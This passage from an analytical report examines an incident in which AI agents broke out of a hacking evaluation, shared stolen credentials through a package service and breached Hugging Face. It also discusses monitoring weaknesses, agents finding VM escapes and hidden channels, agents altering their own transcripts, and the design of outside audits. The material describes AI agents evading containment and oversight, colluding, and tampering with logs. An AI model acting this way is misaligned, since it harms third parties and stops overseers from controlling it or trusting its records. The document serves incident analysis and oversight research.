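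The evaluation then gave these persistent models a reason to go out of bounds. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 are 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

*Containment.* The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all reach the package service, and they used it to exchange notes, share stolen credentials and reach the internet. Their isolation from each other and from the internet depended on this one service, much as the reactor's two generators depended on one fuel tank.

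*Monitoring.* OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had focused them on its staff's use of coding agents. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company was not running them on the July evaluations. The ordinary security tools did raise alerts, but they look for intruders, and a responder who traces strange network activity to a hacking test may well conclude that the test is working as intended.

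OpenAI came closest to preventing the breach at the organisational level. On 27 June its responders knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network, but the evaluation continued. A week later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not appreciate what the board meant, although another team had seen one in May. In Mylius's STPA scenario, a team likewise knows about the problem but leaves the agent running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

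OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The word "rare" is hard to accept because, by OpenAI's own chronology, all three were already present in May. Agents also used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials then, though they did far less damage than the agents in July.

### Stopping, sealing and watching

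OpenAI first suspended all work in its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools with a path to the internet. It also paused RL training of models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The pause was partly a response to early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In a post that August, OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had delayed its research at great cost.

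OpenAI also removed live internet access from frontier training, so agents now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but that the company has not described those safeguards. Unless OpenAI sets a standard in advance, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it restores access because safeguards have improved or because it is commercially impatient.

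Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses an estimated 20 units of computing for every 100 that the monitored models use. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened on 27 June.

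In October OpenAI described the monitoring in more detail. It has four stages, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. A second AI model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the whole episode.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to call a person.

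The first-stage classifiers will miss some things, so OpenAI also sends a random 5 percent of the activity they clear to the second stage, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This sample is useful for estimating how often the classifiers miss something, but it is unlikely to catch a single escape. Even if the classifiers missed fourteen separate escapes, the chance of the sample including at least one would be only about even. Frontier training runs skip the classifiers and go straight to the second stage, so they don't depend on this sample.

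On 18 November OpenAI published a wider scheme, in which monitoring is only one part. It has four layers of protection, and OpenAI changes how much it relies on each as a model moves from research to public use. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once staff or customers give the model wider access, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

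These layers may not be independent. METR worries that future models could learn only to avoid detection, and such a model would defeat both alignment and monitoring at once. OpenAI measures how readable its models' reasoning is, which might give some warning of this problem.

### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the new monitors on recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as saying it believes this would have given responders time to intervene.

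The replay shows that the monitors can recognise the behaviour that led OpenAI to expand them. This was worth checking, because a monitor that missed even that behaviour would be useless. But the replay provides little evidence about how the monitors would handle the next incident, because the people who improved them already knew what the agents had done in July. Those agents also weren't adapting to the new monitors, as a later model might. Even if the July incident had been chosen at random, a monitor that catches only one incident in twenty would have had a 5 percent chance of catching it. Diario TI adds that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result.

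The 30-hour figure also depends on what counts as the escape. It fits the events of 9 July, when agents broke out of their sandbox and reached the internet. But according to OpenAI's chronology, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before internal data was first extracted from Hugging Face's servers. An alert half an hour after agents reached that website would have come much earlier.

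An alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the evaluation run.

A more convincing replay would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not seen. Outsiders could stage several without warning amid ordinary activity, and count both the incidents the monitors detect and the false alarms.

The escape on 20 September was a better test because nobody had arranged it. While trying to identify the author of a blog post, an agent in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and used a public chatbot. The monitors flagged this within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

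Most accounts give those two figures, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds two less flattering details from OpenAI's report. The run did not stop for about two and a half hours. If August's deadline applied to this alert, staff should have either dismissed it or paused the run within about 50 minutes of the escape. OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way, and the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some. Some reviews had treated an agent's failure to find what it wanted as a sign that it had failed to get out.

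The September incident is good evidence that the monitors can catch an unfamiliar escape, but not of how often they do. It also showed that containment had failed again two months after the repairs began, and that people were now the slowest part of the response.

OpenAI stopped frontier training for 11 days and had teams of its most capable hacking agents attack the research environment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without being detected by the monitors. A route that is harder to exploit or easier to detect might still exist. The agents did find ways out of the virtual machines meant to confine them and a hidden channel to communicate with each other. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*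 reports that they also found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging.

These attack tests are the strongest part of the repair by the standard of this reference's second question. They could produce results unfavorable to OpenAI, and they did, so OpenAI changed its systems. It now runs the tests continuously and includes them in its safety cases for training. Their main weakness is that the attackers are OpenAI's own models. A model trying to preserve a way out would have a reason not to report it, so people or another company's models should run some of the tests.

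OpenAI has also dealt with part of September's delay. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't need to have built its own off switch. But the switch helps only after someone has decided to use it, and in September the reviewer was looking at the alert within 18 minutes.

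### When the test is the hazard

OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test of how dangerous they were. Other developers have had similar accidents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure, found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports breaches at three organisations and attributes them to misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Engadget also lists Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI.

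The danger comes partly from good testing practice, because drawing out a model's full ability means removing its refusals and giving it tools and time. OpenAI found afterwards that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in customers' versions. Testing with those in place would be much safer, but it would measure the product rather than the model's full ability.

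A cyber evaluation should have a hazard analysis of the test itself, just as an engineer checks that nobody is in the shaft before letting a lift fall to test its emergency brake. The analysis should list the possible losses, including harm to strangers on the internet. It should also cover broken tasks, because impossible tasks in ExploitGym may have helped set off the attack.

### Who held the evidence

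METR's investigation was a gain in openness. OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the incident. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

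But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It chose the period that the investigators could examine, and they had six days on its premises. It could also remove any information that wasn't already public, except for the scope and terms of the work. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its findings.

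The most serious limit is that METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. There is therefore independent evidence about what the agents did in July, but the account of why training produced such agents, and why staff let the evaluation continue, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that would cover root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that these investigations could take months.

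Aviation investigators also depend on manufacturers, since few other people understand the aircraft, but a manufacturer can't decide which weeks of the aircraft's history the investigators may look at.

The records were also less secure than a flight recorder's. The agents tried to alter the transcripts of their work, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but investigators should be able to tell whether they do. The Indian Express notes that the unalterable records described in OpenAI's September guidelines could make such investigations more reliable.

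A lawsuit is a poor substitute for an investigation because it has to settle who is liable. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's claims are allegations until a court tests them. Any company facing a lawsuit has reason to be careful about what it writes down and publishes. American law reduces this pressure in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of suits for damages. AI companies have no similar protection, so a candid report like OpenAI's could be used against them.

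Nobody outside OpenAI keeps a public record of whether the company carries out its plan of action, either. Readers can follow some items themselves. In August OpenAI said it was developing a way to halt evaluations quickly, and in November it announced the 35-second control. Other items, such as "improving" the models that discourage bad behaviour in training, are too vague to mark as finished.

Reporting near misses might have helped most. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organisations about what its agents did to their systems. The first use of Hugging Face's systems without permission came in May. If OpenAI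 had investigated and reported it then, Hugging Face could have had about six weeks to prepare.

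## Outside assessors inside OpenAI: independent checking and the rules behind it

When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided which weeks of activity METR could examine. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a longer arrangement, in which four outside organisations will study its models and training from inside the company. The terms that OpenAI and the assessors settle before the work begins will largely determine how far anyone should trust the findings.

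### What makes a check independent

Suppose the owner of the lift hires an honest, competent inspector, who hopes to be hired again next year. The owner asks only about the emergency brake, keeps the motor room locked, and decides whether the residents see the report. The lift can stay open even if the inspector finds faults. Nobody has lied, but the inspection gives much less assurance than it appears to. So anyone judging a check should ask who pays, who sets the scope, what access the checker gets, who may publish, and what happens after a bad finding.

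Financial auditing is the standard warning about letting companies pay their own assessors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved years of misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

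One scandal can't show that the fees were to blame. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the researchers' own measurements put it at 59 percent. For about half the factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and their factories cut their pollution. (The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of payment.)

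In aviation, the US regulator, the FAA, lacks the staff to check every part of an aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to employees paid by the manufacturer. A House committee's 2020 investigation of the 737 MAX describes a 2012 simulator test of MCAS, the software involved in both crashes. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

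In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they felt undue pressure. They had full employee-level access, so access alone doesn't make a check independent. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act for it and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them.

### Four agreements with different jobs

OpenAI's announcement, much of which thezvi reproduces, gives each organisation its own subject:

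| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
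| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, for its researchers to study with Goodfire's own tools |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It will also assess OpenAI's monitors, but the two organisations have not yet agreed on the scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work on the training run is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, which would have filled the largest gap in its Hugging Face investigation.

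Transluce has only six weeks, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The limit on publishing is serious because an experimental model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI and Transluce plan another eight weeks or so of work in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's work is closer to engineering than to auditing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run is badly placed to tell the public whether the run was sound.

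### Apollo's four claims

Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo did not say when the work would begin. The team will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
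2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not draw it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A clear counterexample would refute any of these claims, so the assessment could go against OpenAI, but confirming them is much harder. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the records is weak evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving a readable trace. Sampling also limits what the assessment can confirm. If Apollo checked 3,000 records chosen at random from a million and found no attempts, the 3/*n* rule would still allow for up to about 1,000 attempts in the full million, even assuming Apollo recognises every attempt it sees.

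The second claim is harder to support when a model can tell it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. A financial auditor in this position issues a "disclaimer of opinion", which alarms investors, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's formal assessment.

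Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that limits on the published evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

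The terms for conversations with staff are stricter. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer can be mistaken. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm information in writing, and may refuse to give an opinion if the managers won't. Apollo could do something similar, but its refusal would matter less because nobody requires OpenAI to get Apollo's opinion before training or releasing a model.

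### What an earlier pilot found

The November agreements are too recent to have produced findings, but OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort on devices that never left the building.

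They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. This is a good result for two people in three weeks, and OpenAI changed its systems in response.

The public can verify very little of it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had cut from that summary. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

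### Employee-like access

The November agreements followed a much broader promise. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, starting by embedding independent evaluators in each company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access".

OpenAI has agreed to much less than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother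 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with METR's standard from October, under which outsiders would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Their dispute with the company is a reason for some caution about their criticism. But the firings could make current employees more reluctant to speak to an assessor, even if the agreements allow it.

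OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a process for obtaining official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they examine.

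OpenAI has a point, because access to checkpoints and training data allows a far deeper examination than ordinary testing before a release. In April, for example, the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, but couldn't properly test the final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that its fix had worked.

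It still isn't employee-level access, and that could determine what assessors find. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, several people at OpenAI each saw part of the problem, but nobody stopped the evaluation. An assessor would be more likely to discover a failure like that by reading staff messages than by testing a model checkpoint.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has come closer to its pledge, at least with METR. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly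 object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

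Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, comes closest to the problem with Enron's auditor. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. It would therefore not meet a condition proposed in a letter signed by more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

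METR relies on donations, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get teams of resident examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. METR is also there by invitation, unlike bank examiners, who work for an authority that can order changes.

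A separate METR review shows how much a company's redactions can weaken outside checking. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

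Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the missing details could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but a second outside group could reduce the loss by reviewing the full evidence and saying publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion.

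### Rules that could make checks routine

All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could decline to renew them after a bad report. The rules that might change this vary widely in legal force.

The EU has the strongest penalties. Developers that sign the Code of Practice accompanying its AI Act agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable general-purpose models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act's duties, which began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

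The second exception could matter a lot. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers despite having raised money. If qualified evaluators are that scarce, some developers may fail to find one despite trying.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can't examine every release, so auditors would have to study how a company makes decisions and look closely at a sample of them. California's approach includes a registry of auditors. A registry can help keep out firms that are unqualified or have conflicts of interest if the state sets conditions for joining and removes firms that break them, but it can't provide a standard for judging whether a developer is safe.

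The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries no legal penalty. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord but, as thezvi notes, does not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The Accord may have given OpenAI a reason to act, but it leaves the company to decide what kind of assessment is enough.

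Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body. The obvious risk is that they will write standards they already meet. Industry involvement doesn't rule out useful standards, though. Committees that include manufacturers write many of aviation's technical standards, and the FAA decides whether to accept them as a way of complying with its rules. A body run by AI developers would need someone outside the industry with similar power to reject its standards.

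### What would an auditor audit against?

A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against rules, such as those for when a sale counts as income. There are no equivalent rules for when a frontier model is safe enough to train or release. Two competent auditors could see the same evidence and disagree because one tolerates more risk.

The best argument for waiting is that if a law requires auditors to certify safety before anybody knows how to measure it, they will measure what they can, and developers will build towards those measurements. Under a legal limit of 50 hours on a model's time horizon, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed or failed depending only on how METR scored its cheating. A clean certificate could also reassure people more than the evidence justified, as the battery scans on the Boeing 787 did. Evaluators are scarce, and they might spend their time filling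 in forms instead of improving their tests.

But an auditor doesn't need a theory of safe AI to check whether a developer's own statements are true. Suppose a company claims that its staff review 95 percent of priority alerts within 30 minutes. An auditor picks 60 alerts at random and finds that staff met the deadline for 51 of them, or 85 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 73 to 93 percent, so the claim fails. This check requires reliable, timestamped logs. Company audits also began long before detailed accounting standards. Britain made audits compulsory in 1900, but its accountants didn't set up their first standards committee until 1970.

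A serious weakness of auditing against a developer's own claims is that a company can pass by promising very little. Regulators could reduce this problem by listing the subjects on which every developer must make a measurable claim, and auditors could report any that a company has avoided. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, provides part of the legal basis by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it.

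So the case for waiting is convincing for safety certificates but much weaker for audits of whether companies do what they say. Under the November agreements, Apollo and METR will work on some of the hardest open questions about how models behave. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could add that check now, starting with its August rule on pausing after serious alerts.
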